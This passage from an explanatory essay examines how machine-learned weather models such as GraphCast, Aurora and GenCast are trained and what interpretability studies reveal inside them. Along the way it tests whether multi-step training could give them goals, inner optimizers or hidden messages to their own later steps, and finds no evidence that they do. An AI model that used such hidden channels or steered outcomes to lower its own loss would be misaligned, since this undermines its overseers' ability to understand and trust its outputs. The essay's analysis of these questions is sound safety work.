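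Aurora's initial training used more than a million hours of data. The data included reanalyses, analyses, forecasts from physics models and climate simulations, so Aurora learned partly from weather that never took place. The loss was the mean absolute error of a single six-hour step. This stage took about two and a half weeks on 32 GPUs. Bodnar and colleagues found that adding more varied data improved the forecasts, especially of extreme values, and that making the model ten times larger reduced its error by about 6%.

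They then fine-tuned separate versions for different subjects:

- **Air quality.** Aurora forecasts six major pollutants up to five days ahead, although their levels also depend on what people emit. It matched or beat Europe's chemistry-based forecasting system on 74% of comparisons and ran about 50,000 times faster.
- **Ocean waves.** It matched or beat ECMWF's wave model on 86% of comparisons over ten days, after training on only six years of wave data.
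- **Tropical cyclones.** It predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts of several national agencies at all lead times up to five days. For the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, its errors two to five days ahead were 20–25% lower.
- **High-resolution weather.** On a grid with points a tenth of a degree apart, it beat ECMWF's physics model on 92% of comparisons.

Much of this success came from the initial training. For air quality, the fine-tuned model's errors were on average 54% lower than those of a network of the same design trained from scratch.

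Aurora was too large for the multi-step training used for GraphCast. Tracing an error back through 12 steps requires storing the intermediate results of all 12, and at the finest resolution even one step nearly filled a GPU's memory. The developers first fine-tuned the whole network on one or two steps. For longer rollouts, they froze its original weights, trained a small set of additional ones, and used a replay buffer, a store of weather states kept in memory.

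At first, the buffer holds states from the archive. The program draws one of them, say for noon on 3 March, and Aurora predicts the state at 6 p.m. The program scores the prediction against the archive, adjusts the weights and adds the prediction to the buffer. Later it may draw that prediction and have Aurora continue from it to midnight. After many draws, the buffer contains predictions for days after the archive states they started from, so Aurora learns to continue from its own imperfect predictions. The program also occasionally adds new states from the archive.

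The error at midnight changes only how Aurora makes the step from 6 p.m. to midnight. Training does not trace the error back to the earlier step, so it does not adjust the 6 p.m. forecast to make the midnight forecast easier. GraphCast's training did trace errors back to earlier steps, through rollouts of up to 12 steps.

The replay buffer comes from reinforcement learning, where it stores a system's actions and the rewards that followed. Aurora's developers used it to save memory, and their version stores only weather states.

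### The five compared, and what came after them

| Model | Input | Step | Network | Steps scored together in training | Result when published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 1 state, 20 variables | 6 hours | Fourier mixing of patches | 1, then 2 | Close to the physics model for about 3 days |
| Pangu-Weather | 1 state, 69 variables | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | Four transformers, 64 million parameters each | 1 | Errors about 10% below the physics model's |
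| GraphCast | 2 states, 227 variables | 6 hours | Messages on a mesh, 36.7 million parameters | 1, then 2 to 12 | Better than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 comparisons |
| GenCast | 2 states, 84 variables | 12 hours | Diffusion model on a mesh | 1 | Better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 comparisons |
| Aurora | 2 states, variables differ by task | 6 hours | Transformer, 1.3 billion parameters | 1, in places 2, then a replay buffer | Better than HRES on 92% of high-resolution comparisons |

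(In the table, a temperature at two different heights counts as two variables.)

Without multi-step training, Pangu-Weather and GenCast both beat the best physics-based forecasts of their kind. A developer worried that multi-step training gives forecasts credit for their later effects could therefore leave it out and still have an excellent model.

The scores in the table date from 2022 to 2025, and newer models have since scored better. Google now recommends WeatherNext 2 for new projects and keeps GraphCast and GenCast available for research and comparison with the original papers. The code and trained weights of all three are public, so outsiders can study what the networks do internally.

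WeatherNext 2 replaces GenCast's gradual removal of noise with a single pass through the network at each step. The program feeds in a short list of random numbers, which alter the calculation in every layer. The result is a sharp forecast, and a different list gives a different member of the ensemble. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, the 2025 paper on this method, compares the model mainly with GenCast. Google reports that the newer model is about 10–20% better across variables and lead times and makes its forecasts eight times faster. Its developers trained it on CRPS.

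There is also a version specialized for tropical cyclones. No existing system was best at everything, so *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) compares this version with several, including ECMWF's ensemble and a regional American model built for cyclones.

Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, released in 2025, also uses random inputs and a loss based on CRPS to make ensembles. It replaces the Fourier mixing on a flat map with operations designed for a sphere, which removes the artificial edges at the poles. The developers reported realistic weather patterns in forecasts of up to 60 days, although nobody can predict the weather on a particular day that far ahead.

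Because WeatherNext 3 uses satellite and weather-station data, it depends less on a physics model's reconstruction of the atmosphere. It also learned to predict rain from satellite and radar measurements. Google reports that its rain errors are up to 50% lower than in physics-based forecasts. Its grid spacing for temperature near the ground is about 5 kilometres, compared with 25 for WeatherNext 2.

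*AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes an ECMWF model that stays closer to GraphCast, following it in inputs, step length, loss and rollout training. More training data accounted for most of the model's improvement over the previous version in the upper air. Its rain forecasts improved mainly because of a simple rule in the last layer that prevents negative values. Without that rule, the network's errors on dry days were both positive and negative. Removing the negative values afterwards left the positive ones, which appeared on the map as drizzle.

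These changes affect how the models represent uncertainty and which measurements they use, but the loss still compares forecasts with records of past weather.

### What all five models lack

None of the five models has a reward, a way to act, a memory that lasts from one forecast to the next, or any choice about what to compute. Their developers did not include these features, so the models provide no evidence about whether a network that had them would use them.

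The training loss measures how closely a forecast matches the weather that followed, whereas a reward would score what happens in the world. A forecast of a disastrous cyclone therefore gets a low loss if the cyclone came. When a weather service runs GraphCast after training, the program computes no score and doesn't change the weights.

Each model outputs numbers for temperature, wind and other weather variables. People may evacuate a coast because of these numbers, but the model has no output for requesting an evacuation, sending a message or starting another program.

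The models also start afresh with each forecast. If a weather service runs GraphCast at noon and again at 6 p.m., the second run has no access to the first and cannot check whether the earlier forecast was right. Within a rollout, only the predicted weather passes from one step to the next. GraphCast does not learn from new weather unless someone retrains it. Lam and colleagues trained versions on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and found that more recent data gave better forecasts for 2021. Pursuing a plan over several forecasts would be very hard for a system without memory, because it could not keep track of what it had already done.

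The developers fixed the order and amount of computation in advance. Pangu-Weather switches between four networks by a rule its developers wrote. GenCast uses its network 39 times per step in any weather, and GraphCast always runs 16 rounds of messages. GraphCast cannot spend longer on a difficult cyclone or try a second forecast and compare the two. If multi-step training had produced an inner optimizer in GraphCast, its search would have to fit into those 16 rounds, along with the computation that predicts the weather.

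## What the training scores reward, and how far ahead they reach

Developers choose how to score a forecast and how many steps of a rollout to score together. Both choices affect what a low-loss forecast looks like, with visible effects on the maps. Some of these effects could be mistaken for foresight.

### Why squared error favours weather that never occurs

Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 30 hectopascals (hPa) at either town A or town B, with equal chance, and leave the other town's pressure unchanged. A forecast that puts the storm at town A is exactly right half the time. The other half, it misses by 30 hPa at both towns, for a total squared error of 30² + 30² = 1,800. Its expected squared error is therefore 900. A forecast of a 15 hPa drop at both towns always misses by 15 hPa at each, for a total squared error of 15² + 15² = 450. This second forecast has half the expected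 squared error of the first, even though it shows two half-strength storms that will certainly not occur.

The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Meteorologists speak of a double penalty when a misplaced storm counts as an error both where the forecast put it and where it struck. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason models trained on squared error smooth their maps at longer lead times. As more storm tracks become possible, the average over them gets flatter.

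Pangu-Weather and Aurora were trained on absolute error, which rewards forecasting the median instead of the average. With two equally likely towns, every value from −30 to 0 gives the same expected error. With three, each town has a two-thirds chance of no storm, so forecasting no storm anywhere gives the lowest expected total error. That total is 30, compared with 40 for forecasting the storm in one of the three towns.

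A blurred or empty map is a compromise between several possible futures, so it isn't evidence that the network favours one of them. Developers can reduce the blur by changing the loss. The FastNet model, for example, had a final round of training with a loss that compares weather patterns of different sizes. *FastNet* (2025) reports that this made forecasts sharper and more physically consistent but raised their squared error somewhat.

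### Scoring two forecasts together

The CRPS removes the reward for blurring by scoring an ensemble as a whole. For an ensemble of two forecasts x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, the version called the fair CRPS is

½ ( |x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂| ).

The first two terms charge each member for its distance from the outcome. The last term gives a refund when the members disagree. Take town A alone, where the outcome is −30 or 0, and let a program draw each member independently from the true odds:

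- With probability ¼, both members match the outcome and the score is 0.
- With probability ¼, both miss it and the score is ½ (30 + 30 − 0) = 30.
- With probability ½, one matches and the other misses. The refund cancels the charge, so the score is ½ (0 + 30 − 30) = 0.

The average is 7.5. Two members at −15 score ½ (15 + 15 − 0) = 15 every time. Two members that always predict the same town also average 15, so the score penalizes overconfidence as much as blur.

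The draws have to be independent. If the members' forecasts could be coordinated, one would always be −30 and the other 0, and the pair would score zero every time, even if the true odds were nine to one. Lang and colleagues' model, an ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS, prevents this because its members share the same weights but receive separate random numbers, and no member has access to another's forecast.

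The fair CRPS also fails to penalize errors in x₂ when x₁ equals y exactly. The amount it subtracts for the distance between the two members then cancels the penalty for x₂'s error, so x₂ could be off by 500 hPa without worsening the score. Exact matches become more likely when a program stores numbers with few digits to save computing time, as most training programs do. Lang and colleagues therefore mixed 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary CRPS, which for two members subtracts only half as much. With their mixture, when x₁ equals y, the penalty grows by 0.0125 for every hPa x₂ is off, which is enough to pull x₂ back.

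Both versions score one place at a time. An ensemble that placed storms at A and B independently would get the same CRPS as one whose members each had exactly one storm, although a quarter of its members would have two storms and a quarter none. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to many values at once, would penalize the independent placement. In practice the maps stay realistic. Lang and colleagues found that, in wind forecasts one day and ten days ahead, members of the CRPS-trained ensemble kept fine detail that the AIFS trained on squared error lost.

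Using a better score does not make influence over the weather any less useful, because squared error and CRPS are both lower when the weather is predictable. If someone could guarantee that the storm would hit town A, the lowest achievable squared error would fall from 450 to zero, and the lowest achievable CRPS at each town would fall from 7.5 to zero. Only the fixed archive keeps training from rewarding such influence.

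### Why diffusion also keeps storms sharp

GenCast is also trained with a squared-error loss, but its forecasts are sharp because it is a diffusion model. The loss favours the average of only those outcomes that fit the noisy candidate the network receives, and fewer outcomes fit as the noise shrinks.

Suppose the true value at town A is equally likely to be −30 or 0 before anyone looks at the candidate, and the candidate value is −20. If the noise has a typical size of 100, the candidate gives almost no information about which value is true, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is −15.1. With noise of size 10, the best estimate is −24.5. With noise of size 5, a true value of 0 is very unlikely, and the best estimate is −29.9. GenCast's program works through the noise levels from high to low, so by the last rounds its estimate reflects a single storm instead of an average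 of several possible ones.

*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) compares CRPS training with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, on four simulated physical systems. The two methods had broadly similar accuracy over 100-step rollouts, though on one system the CRPS-trained model's errors were 10 to 100 times smaller. Developers therefore have at least two ways to avoid blur without scoring more than one step.

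### How a later score changes an earlier forecast

A small example shows the effect of scoring several steps. A model receives a single number x, such as the temperature at one place, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between x and the same quantity later is 0.95 after one step and 0.82 after two. The model has one adjustable parameter, b. It forecasts bx for the first step, then feeds that forecast back in to get b²x for the second.

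If a quantity has correlation r with x, the expected squared error of a forecast cx is 1 − 2rc + c². The two steps therefore have errors of

1 − 1.9b + b² and 1 − 1.64b² + b⁴.

One-step training minimizes only the first expression, which gives b = 0.95. The second forecast is then 0.9025x, larger than the best two-step forecast of 0.82x. Such a gap arises only when x leaves out part of the state that is relevant to the future. Minimizing the sum of the two errors gives b ≈ 0.916. This raises the first forecast's error from 0.0975 to 0.0987 and lowers the second's from 0.3344 to 0.3279.

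The first forecast is now slightly worse than the model could make it, and the second is better as a result, so the first has become partly a means to the second. Only part of the change in b comes from credit for later effects. The rest occurs because the model, like GraphCast, uses the same parameter for both steps, so a change that suits the second step also alters the first.

Aurora's replay buffer separates the two causes, because it feeds forecasts back in without tracing errors to earlier steps. A model called Mosaic goes further. According to *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026), its developers fine-tuned it on rollouts in which they scored only the last step and traced nothing back. Applied to the small example, these methods give the following results:

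| Training | b | First-step error | Second-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.950 | 0.0975 | 0.3344 |
| Both steps scored, nothing traced back | 0.922 | 0.0983 | 0.3285 |
| Both steps scored, errors traced back | 0.916 | 0.0987 | 0.3279 |
| Second step only, nothing traced back | 0.906 | 0.0995 | 0.3276 |

Credit for later effects accounts for the change from 0.922 to 0.916. First-step accuracy falls most in the last row, where the first forecast gets no credit. So if a weather model trained on rollouts does worse at short lead times, that does not show that its early forecasts have become means to later ones.

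The conflict also disappears if the model can treat the two steps differently. With a parameter of 0.95 for the first step and 0.863 for the second, the forecasts are 0.95x and 0.82x, and both are as good as they can be. Lang and colleagues made this possible for their network by adding an input that is 1 when a step starts from an analysis and 2 when it starts from a forecast.

### What more steps did to GraphCast

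Lam and colleagues compared versions of GraphCast from successive stages of its rollout training, which went from a single step up to 12. As in the small example, versions trained on fewer steps tended to be more accurate at short lead times and less accurate at long ones. The versions with more steps had also trained for slightly longer, but Lam and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. They suggest combining several versions, using each for the lead times at which it is most accurate.

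Some of the long-range improvement comes from blur. Lam and colleagues split the predicted maps into waves of different lengths and measured the strength of each. GraphCast's short and medium waves were weaker than those in ERA5, and they weakened further with lead time. The physics model HRES does not blur its forecasts, which raises its squared error. GraphCast might therefore have beaten HRES mainly by hedging between possible outcomes.

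To check, Lam and colleagues blurred the forecasts from both GraphCast and HRES. For each variable and lead time, they fitted a filter that shrinks the amplitude at each wavelength by a fixed factor to minimize the squared error on weather from 2017, then applied the filters to forecasts for 2018. HRES needed more blurring than GraphCast and gained more from it. GraphCast still had the lower error on 88.0% of the 1,380 comparisons, down from 90.3% without the filters, so its advantage comes mostly from better forecasts rather than from blurring.

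Versions of the network trained on longer rollouts gained less from the extra blurring these filters add, and generally gained only at lead times beyond the length of their training rollouts. Up to that point they had already learned roughly the right amount of blur. They had also learned something besides blur, because they still had lower errors at long lead times than a version trained on few steps, even after that version was given its filter.

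### How later models compare

Later developers have not agreed on how many forecast steps to score. Like GraphCast, ECMWF's operational AIFS is trained on forecasts of up to 12 steps, or three days, although Moldovan and colleagues used rollouts for only about 7,900 of some 268,000 training steps. For their ensemble version, Lang and colleagues used rollouts of two to 12 steps for about a quarter of the main training and traced errors back through the whole chain. The model in *Learning to Advect* (2026) is also trained on rollouts of up to 12 steps, with errors traced back through all of them. Its developers made smaller adjustments to the model in this phase to preserve single-step accuracy.

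Others found that the benefit ran out early:

- For FastNet, *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) reports that extending the training rollouts to 48 hours left errors level or made them larger at every lead time. It also cites an earlier model on a coarser grid that improved up to 12 steps, though four steps were nearly as good.
- *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) finds no consistent effect from longer rollouts, except that short-range forecasts tended to get worse. Changing how much each lead time counted did not help.
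- In *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025), the best number of steps depends on the variable. Forecasts of pressure and rain improved with every step up to six (36 hours), but the CRPS for temperature was best at five steps and for wind at three.

In *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned their WeatherCraft model with the fair CRPS on rollouts of only one and two days. Its ensemble scores improved across lead times up to 15 days.

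Training on long rollouts can also damp forecasts too much when the loss is squared error. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes an AIFS variant with 137 vertical levels instead of 13. Training it on 72-hour rollouts overdamped even patterns more than about 1,900 kilometres across, so the developers limited the rollouts to 36 hours.

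When the network is scored further ahead, it forecasts a calmer atmosphere. This damping lowers the loss only because a forecast close to the average is the safest bet about an uncertain outcome, as −15 was for the two towns. It would be a safety concern if the network were making the weather itself calmer, and so easier to forecast, but the recorded weather does not become calmer when the forecast does.

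Developers can also score a forecast for a distant time without a rollout, by training a network to predict that time in one step. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) tests this with CRPS training on four network designs. Steps of 12 hours and one day worked. At three and five days, all four networks kept improving on their training data, but their forecasts for other dates peaked early and then got worse. This overfitting was stronger at five days than at three.

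*HRRRCast* (2025) notes that rollout training does not carry over naturally to diffusion models, and that several have gone without it. A non-diffusion network described in the paper learns steps of one, three and six hours together instead of using rollout training, so a long forecast needs fewer steps.

A machine-learned weather model can be useful at ranges that were never scored in training. Lang and colleagues scored their ensemble model only up to three days ahead in training, then ran it for 46 days from 260 starting dates. It had smaller average biases than ECMWF's physics model two to six weeks ahead. It also gave better forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pattern of wind and rain that travels around the tropics. When the researchers removed each model's average bias, their model was clearly better for two to three weeks, and after that the two were about equal.

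### Practice on its own mistakes

If blur does not explain all of the gain from multi-step training, the rest most likely comes from practice in using the network's own predictions as inputs. These make up nearly all of its inputs in a ten-day forecast, but in one-step training it receives only recorded states.

Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, examined how different those inputs are. They showed a small classifier ERA5 states and a weather model's forecasts from a single step, in the form in which the model encodes them. To an expert's eye the forecast maps looked physically consistent and indistinguishable from the real ones. The classifier told them apart almost perfectly. Cai and Lin describe the result as a feedback loop, in which errors make the next input less like the training data, the model handles that input worse, and the new errors distort the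 input after it. In simplified form,

error at this step ≈ A × (error at the previous step) + new error,

where A combines the atmosphere's own tendency to amplify small differences with the network's flaws. Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on its own one-step predictions, without long rollouts, and it greatly reduced errors at long range.

Multi-step training gives a network this practice and also credits it for the later effects of each step. List, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*, measured the two benefits separately on small simulated systems, including turbulent flow and flow around a cylinder. They trained more than 400 networks on single steps, on rollouts without tracing errors back between steps, or on rollouts with full tracing. Compared with single-step training, rollouts without tracing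 reduced the error by 33% on average, and rollouts with full tracing reduced it by 92%.

So credit for later effects can help a great deal, more than in the small example above. But the figures may not apply to weather models, because each network in these tests corrected a conventional physics solver, and the error had to be traced back through the solver too. Aurora did very well even though its long rollouts gave it only practice at forecasting from its own output, without credit for later effects. Bodnar and colleagues let its replay buffer hold forecasts up to four days ahead at first, and later up to ten days ahead. Its training therefore scored forecasts more than three times as far ahead as GraphCast's did.

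Chaos limits how far such credit can extend. To adjust the first step for an error at step 50, training must calculate how a small change in the first forecast would alter the fiftieth. List and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that in a chaotic system this effect grows without bound as the rollout lengthens. The adjustments then become enormous and erratic, and training fails. Cutting the chain of calculations between steps avoids this, but the adjustments become less accurate as the rollout gets longer. The atmosphere is chaotic, so developers who want to give a forecast credit for effects many weeks later should face the same problem.

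### Whether influence inside a rollout amounts to a goal

Multi-step training with full tracing gives an early forecast credit for its effects on later scores, so it is not myopic. For GraphCast, this credit extends over 12 steps. But within those steps, a forecast can influence only the network's own next input. The three checks for a goal give different results for this kind of influence.

The behavioural check is whether the outputs would change if their consequences did. The trained network's outputs still would not. GraphCast would produce the same first forecast whether an operator discarded it or gave it to Pangu-Weather to continue from.

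The training process does respond to a change in how one forecast affects the next. If the program in the small example replaces the first forecast with the recorded value before the second step begins, the first forecast has no effect on the second, and the best value of b returns to 0.95 (assuming the correlation from one step to the next stays the same over time). The network and its training together therefore still meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, now with a low total error over three days as the utility, but the training ended before anyone used the model.

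The mechanism check is whether the network represents a later outcome and selects its output accordingly. The model in the small example clearly does not, because it multiplies x by 0.916 and computes nothing about the second step while making the first forecast. Only the procedure that chose 0.916 took the second step into account, as in the Pong example.

GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters and the example has only one, so the example cannot prove that GraphCast works the same way. But the tests do show that the known benefits of multi-step training have simpler explanations. A network can learn the right amount of blur, and learn to handle its own errors, without comparing alternative forecasts.

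A network might also pass information to its own later steps through traces in its forecasts, like those a classifier can detect but experts miss. Full tracing would reward this if the information lowered later errors, and it would be a primitive form of planning across steps. Cai and Lin's results show no sign of it, because the traces they found made later forecasts worse. One could test GraphCast for it by slightly disturbing the finest details of each forecast before the next step. If this made later forecasts much worse than the same disturbance to real states does, those details would be worth examining.

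The models are trained to predict recorded weather, which no forecast can change, so the only influence that multi-step training rewards is a forecast's effect on later forecasts. When a weather service runs GraphCast today, its first forecast also affects the decisions of people who read it, but training never rewarded that effect.

"Goal" is therefore a poor name for what multi-step training adds to GraphCast. An early forecast can serve to improve a later one, as it does in the small example, but improvement here means closer agreement with a fixed record.

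## What tests show about the inside of trained weather models

The loss determines which forecasts training favours, but many different internal processes could produce those forecasts. To study these processes, researchers record the numbers inside a trained network as it runs, alter some of them and see how the forecast changes. Most of this research dates from the past year. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the models have learned real meteorology, so their results bear only indirectly on the mechanism check for goals.

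### Splitting a network's activity into features

GraphCast stores 512 numbers at each of its 40,962 mesh nodes and updates them in 16 rounds. A single number usually reflects several unrelated things. Suppose a node held only two numbers, and a storm added 3 to the first and 1 to the second, while daylight added 1 to the first and 3 to the second. A small increase in the first number could then mean either daylight or a weak storm. The combination (3, 1) would be a much better sign of a storm than either number alone.

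A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that researchers train to find such combinations, which they call features. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, made one for GraphCast that works as follows:

1. An encoder turns a node's 512 numbers into 4,096 scores, one for each feature.
2. The program keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
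3. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's own list of 512 numbers and adds up the results.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the sum is as close as possible to the original 512 numbers.

In symbols, if v is the list of numbers at a node, w₁ to w₄₀₉₆ are the features and b is a constant, then

v ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆,

where at most 32 of the scores α differ from zero. Because the autoencoder can use so few features at a time, each one tends to capture something that recurs. The autoencoder receives no labels for storms or seasons. Researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, by comparing the places and times at which it is active with weather records.

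### Seasons, sea ice and cyclones

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for one step from every six-hourly ERA5 state between 1979 and 2019, and focused on round 8. Many of the features they found followed the time of day or the season. Others were active over rainforests by day, or along the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Two rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from other variables, but stress that they have shown only a correlation. Anything else near the poles that follows the seasons would also correlate with the ice.

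Some of this structure comes from the data rather than from learning. When MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the analysis on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, its features also had daily and yearly cycles. But these features mostly marked out fixed regions of the globe and looked much less like weather.

To find a feature for tropical cyclones, they used maps on which volunteers had marked the cyclones of 2019 to 2021. They rated each feature by its F1 score, which is 1 if the feature picks out exactly the nodes inside cyclones and close to 0 if it is useless. The best feature scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best of the original 512 numbers. A feature would score about 0.48 if half the nodes it marked were inside cyclones and it found half of all the cyclone nodes. The task is hard because nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to one.

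Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders from different random starting points at each of GraphCast's 16 rounds and compared the features with 205 cyclones. At round 8, the best feature's typical F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five autoencoders. In the one they examined most closely, information about position was spread over the equivalent of about 18 features. GraphCast therefore does not appear to store cyclones in a single feature. The features found also depend partly on the autoencoder, so failing to find a feature for something is weak evidence that the network does not represent it.

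Liu and colleagues also tested whether the features match a cyclone's present position or its position six hours later. In each round, they took the feature that best matched the present position and compared it with both positions. From round 8 onwards, it matched the later position better. GraphCast predicts in six-hour steps, so this suggests that the network is forming its next forecast. It does not show that the network computes anything about the weather beyond that step.

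GraphCast also has internal features for atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain. Liu and colleagues report that another 2026 study of GraphCast, by Mathai and colleagues, found that these features track the river's strength and persist from round to round.

Other weather models have had less attention. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) studied a small forecasting transformer called SONNY. Cheon's autoencoder, KAN-SAE, learns a separate response curve for each feature, whereas a standard autoencoder applies the same cut-off rule to all of them. One KAN-SAE feature stays near zero in ordinary weather and rises steeply during European heatwaves. KAN-SAE used 975 of its 1,024 features, compared with 566 for a standard autoencoder, but reproduced SONNY's activity slightly less well. Its best feature peaked 2 degrees from the centre of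 the June 2019 heatwave, while the best standard feature peaked 51 degrees away. Cheon concludes that the learned curves are essential for interpreting such models. This seems too strong, because both autoencoders located Typhoon Mangkhut to within 3 degrees.

Kasteleyn and Lucic, in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, found that Aurora's internal states group mainly by season. A linear boundary could not separate extreme storms from other weather. But the researchers pooled the states across locations before looking for groups, which may have hidden patterns as local as a storm.

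### Turning features up and down

To test whether a feature that matches cyclones plays a part in forecasting them, researchers change the feature while the network is running. MacMillan and Ouellette started GraphCast from the weather of 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida was intensifying, and ran it for ten days. At every step they multiplied the cyclone feature by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Higher factors produced stronger hurricanes. At 1.5 the storm grew out of control, but with the other factors it kept to roughly the same path and died away over land. When the change was moderate, the winds around the eye still balanced the pressure as physics requires.

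GraphCast usually underestimates how fast cyclones intensify. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, tried to correct this with two other features, one associated with convection (rising moist air) and one with rotation near the ground. They changed only the part of a feature's activity f that exceeds its usual level on storm-free days:

new f = f + (α − 1) × (f − usual level).

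If the usual level is 2 and a storm raises the feature to 6, then α = 0 returns it to 2 and α = 2 raises it to 10. Across seven cyclones, setting α to 0 reduced the predicted pressure drop by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the rotation feature. Changing unrelated features that were active equally often worldwide reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because inside the storms the unrelated features were only about 2% as active as the convection features, which left little to remove.

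Amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in the storms' pressure by a median of 51%, but only when Gu and Last picked the best α for each storm in hindsight. When they set α from the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unaltered forecast's 6.4 hPa. The rotation feature had a median error of 2.5 hPa on this test. A simple statistical correction of the finished forecast achieved 2.3 hPa.

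Gu and Last also found a feature that corresponds to no kind of weather but strongly affects the forecast. It is active at the same mesh nodes whatever the atmosphere is doing, even when the experimenters rotate all the weather a quarter of the way round the globe. Removing it raised the error in two-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa level by 1.5 metres, or 19%. So a catalogue of recognizable weather features would leave out part of what GraphCast computes. This feature is unlikely to be anything like a plan, because a plan for a cyclone would have to vary with the cyclone.

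These experiments show that GraphCast uses its cyclone features to forecast cyclones, not that it prefers strong or weak ones. Similarly, an experimenter could deepen a storm in a numerical weather prediction model by adding moisture to the air around it, but this would not be evidence that the model prefers deep storms.

### From a rough forecast to a fine one

Another way to look inside a network is to stop its calculation early and see what forecast it has reached. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, did this with GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. Each network's output stage works only on numbers in the form that the final round of calculation produces, so they trained a simple conversion for each earlier round, the same at every location, to put its numbers into that form. The output stage then turned the converted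 numbers into a weather map.

The maps were already useful before the first round of message passing. For most variables in GraphCast, their error was 30–70% of the error from assuming that the weather would stay the same. Nearly every round then improved the forecast. Early rounds adjusted large patterns and later ones added detail. The typical wavelength of GraphCast's adjustments to the 500 hPa height shrank from roughly 3,000 kilometres to under 600. Aurora and ArchesWeather also worked from large patterns to small ones, despite their different designs. Large-scale winds and pressures were in realistic balance from the start, while smaller patterns came into balance gradually.

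These maps show a single forecast becoming sharper, which is only mild evidence that GraphCast does not compare several candidate forecasts internally. Beylich and colleagues trained their conversions to reproduce the final state, so a rejected candidate stored in some other form would not appear.

### Whether the networks have learned how the atmosphere works

A system that plans must be able to work out what would happen if things were different. A network that had only memorized typical weather sequences could not do this well, so several researchers have tested learned weather models on situations that never occurred.

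In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam ran four textbook experiments on Pangu-Weather. They started from long-term average conditions, which do not resemble the weather on any real day, and added a single disturbance. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the wind pattern that theory predicts. A disturbance in the jet stream over the North Pacific grew into realistic cyclones with fronts. When they altered only the pressure pattern, the winds adjusted to it within about six hours. A small area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic developed into a hurricane if it was deep enough, but not if they removed the moisture from the air. A network probably could not respond this way without having learned something general about the atmosphere.

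In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) compared FuXi, a learned model, with WRF, a physics model. For each of 12 typhoons, they searched for the starting error of a given size that would most damage the forecast five days later. Their program began with a random error. It ran FuXi forward, traced the damage back to the starting state, and adjusted the error to increase the damage, repeating these steps 200 times. They then added the resulting error to WRF's starting state, although the search had used only FuXi.

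The errors found with FuXi also grew faster in WRF than random errors and the other kinds tested. For Typhoon Chanthu, the same starting error moved the forecast storm more than 1,400 kilometres off its track in both models. The locations of the errors were also sensible. The error designed to disrupt the forecast one day ahead was concentrated near the typhoon, while the one for five days ahead was spread across a much wider area, as far as the mid-latitude winds over western China. FuXi has evidently learned a good deal about which distant weather affects a typhoon and when.

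Learned models differ more in how well they keep their variables consistent with one another. In the real atmosphere, temperature, wind and pressure constrain one another, so a correct temperature should help to correct the winds. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, a 2026 study, tested this by giving FourCastNet, Aurora, GraphCast and Prithvi WxC perfect values for one variable partway through a 60-day forecast. The two models built as general-purpose "foundation" models did better than the other two, spreading the correction sensibly to other variables even in the tropics, where scientists had long thought this mostly failed.

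Learned models do worst with very small disturbances. In physics models, tiny errors grow fastest at first, which is why even near-perfect observations would not allow detailed forecasts much beyond two weeks. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks this rapid early growth. Tiny starting errors stayed small for far too long, as if the weather were predictable indefinitely. With errors about as large as in present-day analyses, Pangu-Weather behaved much like a physics model. This fits the results for FuXi, since Pu and colleagues chose errors of about that size and removed detail finer than about 200 kilometres from the search.

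The subtitle of *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug of accurate models. It could be considered a feature because training scores a network on the average size of its errors, and the inputs do not record the smallest disturbances reliably, so ignoring them may lower the loss. But it also makes the networks bad at predicting the eventual effect of a very small push on the atmosphere.

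### Weather beyond the training data

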